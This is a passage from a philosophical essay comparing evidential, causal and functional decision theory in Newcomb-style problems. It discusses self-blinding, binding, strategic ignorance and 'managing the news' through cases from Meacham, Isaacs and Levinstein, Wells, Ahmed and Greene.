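The post offers the EDT agent a trick, though eva_ admits that it stretches the rules. The agent goes on stage blindfolded, asks an FDT agent in the audience which box to take, and takes that box without looking. The adviser can see everything the policy depends on, but the EDT agent hears only the name of a box. If the hosts foresee that the EDT agent will follow the advice, they cooperate, and it gets $275 on average.

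The same trick would get the agent $301 in the four-box game, where the adviser would name a box with the least money. If the hosts expected the EDT agent to take one of the other three boxes instead, each would want its own box not to be the emptiest, so none would add money and every box would hold $1. The EDT agent therefore follows the advice, because doing so is evidence that the boxes are full, while ignoring it is evidence that they are nearly empty. A CDT agent would ignore the advice if it thought the amounts might differ, because no other box could contain less than the one named.

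Economists often assume that a designer who controls the players' information needs only to tell each player what to do, provided that the players will be willing to obey. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, shows that in games where the players are uncertain about the situation, this is guaranteed to be enough only if they can be expected to settle on the outcome the designer prefers. In one of his examples, two players are told which actions to take but not which roles they have. It is stable for both to obey, but also for both to do the opposite. If the designer also told them their roles, obeying would be the only stable outcome.

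The adviser in the four-box game can't use that remedy, because telling the EDT agent how much money is in each box would make it take the fullest one. But the EDT agent has its own reason to obey the adviser, since it regards obeying as evidence that the hosts filled the boxes.

Following the advice is riskier in the five-box game. If the hosts fail to cooperate, the adviser may send the agent to a box with a grenade. Following the advice is worth about $123 more than looking for a safe box, so an agent that values its life at $1,000,000 should follow it only if the chance of a grenade is below about 1 in 8,000. eva_ doesn't consider following the advice a good way to choose, even for an agent that trusts the hosts that much, and thinks a decision theory that recommends it is probably a bad one.

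## Is it fair to give the agent a blindfold?

In eva_'s story of the four-box game, the EDT agent brings a blindfold and a scale on stage, while the CDT agent brings nothing. A reader of *two new newcomb variants* complained that this was somewhat unfair, and eva_ agreed.

eva_ then suggested something for the CDT agent. If it learned the rules before the hosts made their predictions, it could put on an explosive collar that it can't take off and that kills it unless it chooses the box with the least money. The hosts would then fill every box, and the agent would leave with $301, as much as an FDT agent gets with no equipment. An EDT agent would use the collar too if it had one. The explosive is more than the job needs. No two boxes can differ by more than $300, so an unavoidable fine of $301 would do.

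eva_ gives two reasons why the blindfold is easier to use. The agent can put it on after the hosts have acted, as long as it hasn't yet seen the boxes, and the technology is much simpler. eva_ also admits to having chosen the blindfold mostly because it made a more interesting story than the collar.

### The same equipment for everyone

We can test the complaint by giving all three theories the same devices at the same times. Suppose an agent faces the transparent Newcomb problem with no device, with a blindfold, or with a way of binding itself. It is offered the device either before the prediction or afterward but before it sees the boxes. The predictor bases her prediction on what the agent will do if the second box is full, and she foresees any device it will use, even one it gets after she has left. The devices are free, and the agent can turn them down.

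| Device and time of the offer | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Blindfold, before the prediction | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,010 |
| Blindfold, after the prediction | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,010 |
| Binding, before the prediction | $990,010 | $990,010 | $990,010 |
| Binding, after the prediction | $11,000 | $990,010 | $990,010 |

The FDT agent needs neither device. It would turn down even a free blindfold, because it expects to make $10 more by looking and then taking the $1,000 if the second box is empty.

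A binding contract to take one box helps the CDT agent only if the agent signs it before the prediction. After the prediction, the contract would cost the agent $1,000 whether the box is full or empty. The EDT agent would sign at either time, because signing is evidence that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two meanings of "binding". It can mean having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome a plan would have had, or having the willpower to carry out any plan one makes. In the table, binding means having the extra option. Meacham argues that willpower makes no difference to an agent that follows EDT or CDT, since an agent that carried out a plan its theory rejected would no longer be following the theory.

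The EDT figures for devices offered after the prediction depend on the predictor having foreseen the offer. If she had no idea that the agent would get a blindfold, she predicted that it would look and take both boxes, so the second box is almost certainly empty, and putting on the blindfold doesn't change that. But the blindfold is worth wearing if the chance that she foresaw the offer is above 1 in 980, and binding is worthwhile if the chance is above about 1 in 98,000.

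So the CDT agent isn't worse off for lacking a blindfold, since it would do just as badly with one. The complaint is stronger if it is about which device eva_ chose and when the agents learned the rules. If both agents had been able to buy a collar before the predictions, they would have done equally well. Their results would also have been equal if neither had heard the rules until it had seen the boxes. EDT's real advantage over CDT is that it can still use a device after the prediction, and this advantage remains when both agents have the same equipment.

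### Does a blindfold change the problem?

One might object that a blindfolded agent isn't facing the transparent Newcomb problem, which stipulates that the agent sees what is in the boxes. An agent that covers its eyes is in effect facing the standard problem, where nobody doubted that EDT agents do well.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about binding. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that binding can save perfectly rational agents from sure losses. Meacham discusses one of their cases, Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from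 Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any one piece doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many others, so she is better off taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues don't think Eve chose irrationally. In their view, agents face particular decisions at particular times, and if each decision is rational, the series has no further fault. Eve's trouble is that she can't bind herself. If Satan let her commit to stopping after a certain number of pieces, she could eat most of the apple and stay in Eden.

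Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. It holds that if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents that can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues didn't state the principle explicitly, but they confirmed to Meacham that they held it.

The Binding Principle would excuse EDT's poor result in the transparent Newcomb problem, because an EDT agent would bind itself before seeing the boxes if it could. It wouldn't excuse CDT's poor result in every version of the standard problem. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent can't influence that prediction by binding itself, so it takes both boxes and gets only the $1,000. Binding also can't help an EDT agent that has known from the start what is in the box. It never had a chance to bind itself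 before finding out, so it takes both boxes too.

Meacham rejects the principle because giving the agent a way to bind itself adds to its options, which changes the decision problem. If someone objects that EDT leads agents to disaster in one situation, saying that they would be fine in another doesn't answer the objection.

Meacham compares the Binding Principle with a similar principle about randomising. Suppose Death predicts which of two cities a man will flee to. If the man follows CDT, then as soon as he settles on one city, the other looks safer. This instability tends to disappear if he can choose by a coin toss that Death can't predict. Meacham argues that this doesn't excuse CDT, because a man with such a coin is in a much better position, with an even chance of surviving. Omniscience would help him too, but a theory's bad results can't be excused just because omniscient agents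 would avoid them.

Schwarz accepts the comparison but not the conclusion. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that they also need to be able to bind themselves. On his view, a rational agent could take one box because it had bound itself to, but could never rationally decide to take one box when the time came.

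Meacham does accept a weaker principle. If *no* decision rule can avoid a bad result without binding, then the result doesn't count against any particular rule. But this doesn't help EDT, because some rules do avoid the bad result. Meacham's own example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would originally have wanted to bind itself to do. Let *S* be a complete strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and let *W* be a way the world might turn out. In the evidential version of the theory, the value of a strategy is

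the sum over *W* of Pr₀(*W* | *S*) × *u*₀(*W*),

where Pr₀ and *u*₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. In the transparent Newcomb problem, this means leaving the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million. The agent doesn't need willpower or an earlier plan to follow this rule. Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive results of its own. It would send an alcoholic to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she thinks she will probably drink once she is there.

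### A principle for blinding

One could defend EDT with a parallel Blinding Principle, which would excuse a theory's bad result if it arose only for agents that couldn't keep themselves ignorant. Meacham's main objection applies here too. He defines a decision problem by the agent's beliefs, its utilities and the acts available to it. Binding adds to the available acts, and a blindfold changes what the agent believes when it reaches the boxes, so each gives the agent a different problem. The weaker principle doesn't help either, since FDT and cohesive decision theory both recommend taking one box even when the agent can see the million.

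A Blinding Principle would also excuse fewer bad results. Binding would save Eve, but staying ignorant wouldn't, because another piece of apple is worth having whatever she knows about the others. Binding would also help an EDT agent in the transparent problem where ignorance wouldn't, if the predictor bases its prediction on how the agent would respond to seeing a full box.

Blinding does work as well as binding in a case by Arntzenius that Meacham discusses. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose the bet. EDT favours the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So the agent always bets on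 the Red Sox and can expect to lose a net $7 over the ten games.

A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time, and can expect to gain $7. Meacham notes that an EDT agent could get the same result by binding itself to bet on the Yankees. But it could also wear earplugs. If it doesn't hear the forecast, it expects to gain $0.70 from a bet on the Yankees and lose $0.70 from a bet on the Red Sox, so it chooses the Yankees without having to bind itself.

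The Blinding Principle is more plausible than the Binding Principle in one respect, because it relies on a more common ability. Meacham doubts that people generally have the devices needed to randomise their choices, and irrevocable commitments can be just as hard to arrange, but most people can shut their eyes. If an EDT agent knows the rules in advance, it will see the boxes only if something prevents it from looking away. It would therefore face the transparent problem less often than one might think. This doesn't answer Meacham's objection, though, because under EDT an agent that has seen the million should still take both boxes. If that choice is wrong, it is wrong even when the agent could have avoided seeing the million.

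### What needing a device costs

An FDT agent gets $990,010 in the transparent problem without any equipment, whereas an EDT agent has to find a blindfold, put it on in time and perhaps pay for it. A monopoly seller of blindfolds could charge the EDT agent almost everything it stood to gain, and a monopoly seller of binding contracts could do the same to a CDT agent before the prediction. An FDT agent wouldn't pay for either.

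Meacham describes a related weakness, using an idea from Skyrms. A decision rule is self-recommending if an agent that follows it would also choose it as the rule to follow. Meacham sets aside cases where the agent expects to forget things, change what it wants or break the rule, because the test is too demanding there. EDT still fails the test in the transparent problem. Before an EDT agent sees the boxes, it expects to do much better by following a rule that tells it to take one box. If it can bind itself, it can do as well by following EDT as by following any other rule. With only a blindfold, EDT would still fall $10 short.

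An EDT agent can reply that it never had the option of getting the million for free, because it knows it wouldn't take only one box after looking. Meacham's alcoholic is in a similar position. She would most like to go to the bar and not drink, but she doesn't expect to manage it, so under EDT she should stay at home. Her choice to stay in isn't wasteful, and neither is the agent's choice to pay for a blindfold.

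But the alcoholic stays at home because she might fail to follow her own rule, whereas the EDT agent needs the blindfold because it will follow its rule perfectly. The reply therefore shows that an EDT agent is right to buy the blindfold, given how it will choose, but not that EDT is as good a theory as one that never needs a blindfold.

### Can any theory be made to lose?

A defender of EDT might say instead that every theory has problems in which its followers do badly. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who offers FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents great ones. An engineer who expected to meet this person would be wise not to build an FDT agent. A commenter replied that no decision theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it, so the example can hardly count against FDT.

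Punishing a particular choice is harder than punishing a particular theory. If a predictor rewarded agents for taking both boxes, EDT would recommend taking both, and its followers would get the reward. *Poor one-boxers*, a post on Schwarz's blog, says it is difficult to reverse Newcomb's problem so that two-boxers get the better deal, and reports Lewis's conjecture that it can't be done.

Newcomb's Revenge avoids this by using two problems. In it, a demon rewards agents that would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes when facing the demon, but FDT and EDT agents do badly because they would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

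An EDT agent that expected to meet this demon would want the opposite of a blindfold: to always carry spectacles that let it see into closed boxes. In Newcomb's problem it would then see what was in the opaque box and take both boxes, so the demon would reward it. Whether the agent should want to see therefore depends on which predictor it is more likely to meet. Schwarz says we can't tell whether Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge is more likely without more information about the world. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that people often reward trustworthiness, much as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem, and that demons who punish it are rare. Schwarz answered that Newcomb-like problems may seem common only if we assume that people care about nothing but simple things like money. Real people also care about others, their own integrity and their reputation.

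This suggests that we could also equip the agent with different preferences. Schwarz points out that an agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer even if it follows CDT, because it would rather be ruined than give in. A blackmailer who knows this has no reason to threaten it. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

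Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude Newcomb's Revenge as unfair because its demon responds to what the agent would do in a different problem. In a passage that Schwarz quotes, they claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems. In these problems, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand.

Schwarz doubts that this definition of fairness is neutral. He thinks EDT will often do better than FDT if "depends" means evidential dependence. A CDT agent could object that even the standard Newcomb problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He also sees no difference in fairness between Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge, since each rewards agents for being disposed to choose in a certain way.

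Even if we accept the definition, it doesn't guarantee that an EDT agent will benefit from a blindfold. Putting one on is an action within the problem, so a predictor could fairly leave the box empty for any agent that did so. An EDT agent with no other device would then get $11,000 whether or not it looked, while an FDT agent would still get $990,010. The need for a blindfold is therefore a real weakness of EDT, and a defender can't dismiss it by pointing to a demon who punishes one-boxers in some other problem.

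### Ignorance as an ordinary tactic

Game theorists don't regard keeping oneself ignorant as cheating. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat can't influence someone who can't receive it, so being out of reach can be an advantage. The agent that never reads its mail uses this tactic in mechanical blackmail, provided the blackmailer takes its habit into account. A CDT agent could do the same, because never reading its mail would cause the blackmailer not to start her program.

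An agent can also use ignorance to influence its own later choices. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) considers an agent deciding how much to consume of something that affects its future welfare. The agent doesn't know how large the effect is, but it can find out for free. Its preferences are inconsistent over time, and it can't commit itself to what it will later consume or learn. Carrillo and Mariotti show that such an agent may deliberately stop learning before it knows everything it could. They treat its successive selves as players in a game and report that, in every equilibrium where the agent stops learning early, these selves do better than if they learned everything.

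An example that isn't from the paper shows how this can happen. Tomorrow an agent will be offered a drink that gives it 10 units of immediate pleasure and later does it either 12 or 32 units of harm, with equal probability. Today it thinks the drink is a bad idea either way, but tomorrow it will give later harm only half as much weight as immediate pleasure. If it has learned that the harm is 12, it will count this as 6 and have the drink. If it has learned that the harm is 32, it will count this as 16 and refuse. If it doesn't know, it will count the average harm of 22 as 11 and refuse. By not finding out, it avoids a drink that it now expects to regret.

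Like the EDT agent, this agent can't commit itself, expects to choose badly if it learns more, and therefore prefers not to learn. But its problem is that it will weigh pleasure and harm differently tomorrow. The EDT agent always wants as much money as possible, and only its evidence changes when it looks in the boxes.

Schelling's tactic and the one that Carrillo and Mariotti describe both work by causing a blackmailer or the agent's later self to act differently, so CDT can recommend them. A blindfold that an EDT agent puts on after the prediction can't influence the predictor. It does lead the agent's later self to take one box instead of two, but a CDT agent would regard that as a loss of $1,000. The EDT agent values the blindfold only for the evidence it provides.

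## Is it irrational to avoid the evidence?

In 1981, Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein quote his complaint that it "commends the ostrich as rational". The proverbial ostrich hides its head in the sand to avoid seeing a danger, which doesn't remove the danger. An agent that would pay $979,000 not to look in a box seems to be acting like the ostrich.

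Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis's criticism of EDT is right but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. FDT and cohesive decision theory also recommend one-boxing, but not because it would be good news. Supporting the criticism requires a case in which an EDT agent pays for good news and gets nothing else.

### Later choices and bad news

A woman on a diet might ask her husband not to tell her where he put the biscuits, because she would eat them if she knew. She avoids the information to control what she will later do. A man waiting for medical results might leave the letter unopened only to spare himself bad news, although reading it would change neither his health nor anything he does about it.

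EDT gives an agent no reason to behave like the patient, unless the agent counts dread itself as a harm. Suppose the agent has only one act left, *A*, and looking is no evidence about what the answer is. Then

the sum over *E* of Pr(*E*) × *u*(*A* | *E*) = *u*(*A*).

A good answer would raise the agent's expectations and a bad one would lower them, but beforehand these effects balance exactly, so the agent wouldn't pay anything to stay ignorant.

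In Optional Newcomb, the agent is like the dieter, since it pays only to stop its later self from taking both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this explanation and say only that the case may be troublesome for EDT.

Isaacs and Levinstein also report that Ahmed prefers a narrower definition, on which a theory is ostrich-like if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, since taking it is no evidence that anything is fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think EDT can recommend a less direct way of managing the news that is also irrational.

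### Paying to see more red lights

In their case, called Torture, kidnappers hold a man named John. They toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually release him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before John learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell with a coloured light. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green.

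If the light is green, John has nothing to decide. If it is red, he may pay $1 to rig the device to show red in any future round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John now sees a red light. Paying in the second round achieves nothing, but he can't tell which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever the light is red.

If John doesn't pay, he can infer that he never pays. The light is then an honest signal, and his probability of torture is 90%. If he does pay, he may be looking at a light that he rigged himself. He will have seen, or will see, one of two sequences:

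- Red then red. The second light carries no information, so the probability of torture is 90%.
- Green then red. The two lights cancel out, so the probability is 50%.

Since John doesn't know which sequence he is in, his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, and under EDT he should pay if he minds torture enough.

To see where the good news comes from, imagine 1,000 prisoners, 500 of whom face torture.

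| | Red lights seen by those who face torture | Red lights seen by those who will go free | Share seen by those who face torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

Paying adds 45 red lights to each group and saves nobody from torture. It makes each red light slightly weaker evidence of torture, but only because there are more of them. The payers spend an average of $1.09 each, and half of them still face torture.

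At these odds, paying lowers John's probability of torture by 3.3 percentage points. It costs him about $1.92 in expectation, because if he pays in this round, he probably pays in the other one too. An EDT agent would therefore pay if it valued avoiding torture at more than about $58.

Isaacs and Levinstein find this worse than Optional Newcomb because no later decision depends on whether John pays. EDT agents also can't defend themselves here by pointing to better outcomes. They usually leave Newcomb's problem with the million, but in Torture they suffer as often as CDT and FDT agents, who keep their money.

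Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone who gets migraines. A company can warn her the day before each one, and for an extra fee it will also send her false warnings at random. With the false warnings, each warning would be less alarming, but she would have just as many migraines. Under EDT, she shouldn't pay the fee, because paying is no evidence that she will have fewer migraines. But if she has just received a warning, learning that she had paid earlier would be good news. John pays now to get evidence that he paid earlier.

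Ignorance doesn't cause this mistake. John's trouble begins when he sees the red light, and before the first round he would pay up to $1.09 to be sure of avoiding the whole procedure. A blindfold alone wouldn't help, because he gets the offer only if the light is red. But if the kidnappers made the offer whatever the colour, a blindfolded John would keep his dollar. The right kind of self-blinding would therefore remove the objection that Torture raises against EDT.

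### What should John believe when he sees red?

The table treats each red light as equally likely to be the one John is looking at. Some philosophers would reject this under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the principle that information about one's own place in the world shouldn't affect one's beliefs about what the world is like. John can't tell one red light from another, so under the thesis he can conclude only that he sees red in at least one round. This happens to 99% of prisoners if the coin landed tails and to 19% if it landed heads, whether or not they pay. His probability of torture is then about 84% either way, so EDT recommends keeping his money.

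Isaacs and Levinstein reply that most philosophers reject the thesis, partly because of cases like this one. Suppose the device replaces each green light with the sequence green, green, red, and each red light with green, red, red. The sequences are as informative as the single lights. But John is now certain to see both colours, so under the thesis he can learn nothing from them.

They also use a trick from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum to change the case so that the thesis makes no difference. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, all the major views about such evidence lead to the same figures, 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't.

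An EDT agent could still avoid paying if it refused to treat its response to a dim light as evidence about its response to a bright one. If the dim light came second, John can have rigged it only by paying when he saw the bright one. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, considers a similar escape in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where experimenters put an agent to sleep, wake it once or more depending on a coin toss, and erase its memory of each waking. In Conitzer's version, the agent wakes in white or black rooms and is offered bets that together guarantee a loss. It could avoid the loss by never treating its choice in a white room as evidence about its choices in a black one. Conitzer finds this highly unappealing, because we can suppose a brain examination has shown that the colour of the room doesn't affect how the agent decides.

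Memory loss can also mislead an EDT agent that has no opportunity to manage the news. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), the agent wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each waking it can choose Left, which pays 5 on heads, or Right, which pays 2 on tails. Before the toss, always choosing Left has an expected value of 2.5, and always choosing Right has an expected value of 2. Suppose the agent assigns tails a probability of 2/3 when it wakes, as many philosophers recommend. It then values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, because choosing Right now is evidence that it does so at both wakings. It chooses Right because it counts the extra waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff.

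A defender of EDT might therefore blame the result in Torture on the way John forms beliefs after losing his memory. That defense is hard to maintain for the version with bright and dim lights, where the rival rules for forming those beliefs agree. Isaacs and Levinstein add that memory loss isn't essential, because John could instead have a twin who is sure to make the same choices. The tickle objection doesn't help EDT either, since the evidence comes from John's choice and not from any feeling he has beforehand. They allow that John might keep his money if he were limited to acts that still look best once he expects to perform them. But they doubt that rationality requires this limit, partly because it sometimes rules out every option.

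Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of managing the news that involves neither memory loss nor a predictor. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it would need a $1,000 medical check-up. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 would then be evidence of a ray and therefore worth −$900, so it takes the $1. This depends on a strange starting belief, since an agent that expected to take the $100 would take it. But nothing in EDT corrects the belief, because the agent acts as it expected to.

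### A forecast not worth hearing

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) objects to EDT on more general grounds. He thinks a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He calls one version of this maxim Desire Reflection, and argues that standard EDT violates it and standard CDT doesn't.

One of his examples is the series of bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, in which an EDT agent does better by an average of $1.40 a game if it wears earplugs than if it hears a perfect predictor's forecasts. It would therefore pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear them.

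Ahmed and Price replied in 2012 that Arntzenius had mixed up two points of view. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out their reply and accepts it. Before the forecast, the agent expects to do better by betting on the Yankees, and EDT recommends that bet. EDT recommends the Red Sox only after the forecast, when that is the better bet. Among agents that have heard they will win, those that bet on the Red Sox gain $2 and the others gain $1. Among those that have heard they will lose, the Red Sox bettors lose $1 and the others lose $2. So EDT never recommends the bet that the agent expects at the time to do worse.

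This defends each piece of advice but not the sequence, because the agent still wants in advance not to hear the forecast. Wells therefore considers a version in which the agent can pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. An EDT agent would pay. Wells shows that a CDT agent that can predict its own choices would not follow the policy of saving its money and betting on the Yankees whatever it hears.

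Suppose the CDT agent hears that it will lose. The Yankees will then win only if it bets on the Red Sox. It prefers to bet on the Yankees only if it thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning, which means it must think it has less than a one-third chance of betting on them. So it prefers whichever team it expects not to bet on. To avoid this instability, it pays the fee as well. Arntzenius says that CDT makes a steady profit, but he acknowledges in a footnote that this assumes the agent has no beliefs about which bet it will choose.

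### An equal chance at the money

Wells wants a problem in which EDT agents end up poorer solely because of their choices. He argues that Newcomb's problem can't show that CDT agents choose badly, because the predictor makes less money available to them. He compares it to a game in which an observer puts the million in the box for anyone with blue eyes. If blue-eyed players leave the $1,000 behind and green-eyed players take both boxes, the blue-eyed players get rich because of their eye color, not because they chose well.

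For the same reason, Wells doesn't fault an EDT agent for refusing to look in the box. He discusses a problem he calls Viewcomb, which is like Optional Newcomb, and notes that EDT agents end up richer than CDT agents even after paying the fee. Agents that look and then take one box do better still, but he considers doing so insane and attributes their success to the opportunities the predictor gives them.

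His own problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, begins with a fair coin. A box contains a cheque for $6,000 if the coin lands heads and a bill for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying it has no advantage, so this part of the problem is easy.

After someone has filled the box, a reliable predictor predicts whether the agent will buy it. She then sets a light as follows:

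| | She predicts that the agent will take it for free | She predicts that the agent will buy it |
|---|---|---|
| The box contains the cheque | Light on | On or off, by a coin toss |
| The box contains the bill | On or off, by a coin toss | Light off |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

Suppose first that the predictor is perfect and that an EDT agent sees the light on. If the agent buys the box, she predicted this, and the light could be on only if the box contains the cheque, so the agent is certain to gain $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it contains the bill, so this option is worth only $2,667 and the agent buys the box instead.

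If the light is off and the agent takes the box for free, the box certainly contains the bill, and the agent loses $4,000. If the agent buys the box, there is a one-third chance that it contains the cheque, and the expected loss is $3,667, so the agent buys it again. Wells shows that the agent does the same if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

Before looking at the light, the agent doesn't want to buy the box. The coin is fair whatever the agent chooses, so on average taking the box for free gains $1,000 and buying it loses $2,000. The agent knows that it will buy the box if it sees the light, so it pays not to see it. A CDT agent looks at the light and takes the box for free, because its choice can't change what's in the box.

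| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent: looks, takes the box for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| EDT agent: pays the fee, takes the box for free | $4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| EDT agent if it looked: buys the box | $3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

Each agent has an even chance of finding the cheque, and the coin flip determines whether it will before the predictor does anything. Wells concludes that the EDT agent is poorer because EDT gives it bad advice. He also rejects the excuse that the EDT agent couldn't bind itself, because the CDT agent can't either and still makes money.

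The EDT agent does worse because it pays for the blindfold. If it could shut its eyes for free, it would take the box and average $1,000, as the CDT agent does. Ignorance can fully replace commitment here because the best policy makes the same choice whether the light is on or off. But this doesn't answer Wells, because the CDT agent wouldn't need to shut its eyes, and the EDT agent would pay as much as $3,000 to do so.

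### Are the two agents facing the same problem?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents with the same opportunities. He argues that Wells's example could describe any of four problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them. He also offers a different case in which CDT agents do worse than EDT agents with the same opportunities.

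Isaacs and Levinstein side with Ahmed, even though they reject EDT. They point out that Wells's agents have different beliefs about what they will do. The EDT agent expects to buy the box if it looks, while the CDT agent expects to take it for free. If the CDT agent also expected to buy the box after looking, it would pay the $2,000 too, since losing $1,000 on average is better than losing $2,000. If a decision problem includes the agent's beliefs, the two agents face different problems.

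However, the agents' beliefs differ because each correctly expects to follow its own theory. If that is enough to make their problems different, it will be hard to compare two theories fairly in any problem where an agent has to predict its own later choices. Ahmed's objection does show that the agents in Wells's case differ in more than their choices. It seems less successful as a defence of paying the fee, since the EDT agent needs to pay only because it will later follow EDT.

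The philosopher Brian Weatherson instead takes Wells's case to show that arguments from who gets richer are no good, though he notes that not everyone is convinced. He gives his own case, a signalling game against a demon that is excellent at predictions, to show that EDT foreseeably does worse than some versions of CDT. EDT's supporters then can't consistently cite their winnings in Newcomb's problem as an argument for EDT.

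### Which success counts?

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks that success matters but that EDT isn't successful enough. In Greene's view, EDT's winnings in the standard problem don't vindicate it, because it doesn't do as well in the transparent problem.

Greene compares evaluating decision theories to testing medicines. Before asking which choice works best, we have to decide what the experiment will vary and what it will hold fixed. This gives three ways to compare one-boxing with two-boxing:

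| What the experiment varies | Best in the standard problem | Best in the transparent problem |
|---|---|---|
| The act, holding the prediction fixed | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
| The act, holding fixed only what it gives no evidence about | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| The theory that the agent follows | A theory that recommends one-boxing | A theory that recommends one-boxing |

EDT's advice matches the middle row. Greene argues for the last row because, although false beliefs, limited abilities or bad luck can keep an agent from its goals, it would be odd if its rationality did too. On this view, Wells and Arntzenius find it insane to leave the $1,000 beside a visible million because they are evaluating acts, while those who recommend leaving it are evaluating theories.

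Greene follows Meacham in distinguishing problems by the acts available, so what an agent wins by having a blindfold wouldn't count in EDT's favour here. Greene's method also supports the verdict against paying in Torture. Neither John's choice nor his decision theory affects the coin, so he can only lose money by following a theory on which he should pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the ability to use information part of their case for FDT. They give three arguments for taking one box even when the million is visible. One is that an agent would have bound itself to do so if it could, and another is that FDT agents who do so get richer. The remaining argument starts from a claim they call a commonplace of economics, which is much the same as Good's theorem. They see information as a tool that an agent can ignore, for example when it expects someone to lie, so they find it alarming that an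 EDT agent can expect to suffer from learning more. FDT agents don't have this problem, because they act as they would have bound themselves to act.

The common view that avoiding information is irrational is a weak objection to EDT by itself, since Schwarz's cases show that CDT agents may also pay to avoid information. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the argument from winnings, which they say gives the other two arguments their force. They also say they would plausibly endorse self-binding or self-blinding if either were important for getting more utility. Their complaint is therefore that an agent with a better theory could have looked at the evidence and done at least as well.

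Even an FDT agent would pay for a blindfold in some problems. Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time fills the second box if she predicts that the agent will keep a blindfold on, regardless of which boxes it takes. An FDT agent would wear the blindfold and take both boxes, which is worth $991,000, compared with $11,000 if it looked. Like an EDT agent, it would pay up to $980,000 for the blindfold. But seeing the contents wouldn't lead the FDT agent to choose badly. It would avoid looking only because the predictor penalises looking, so the information isn't free in the sense that Good's theorem requires.
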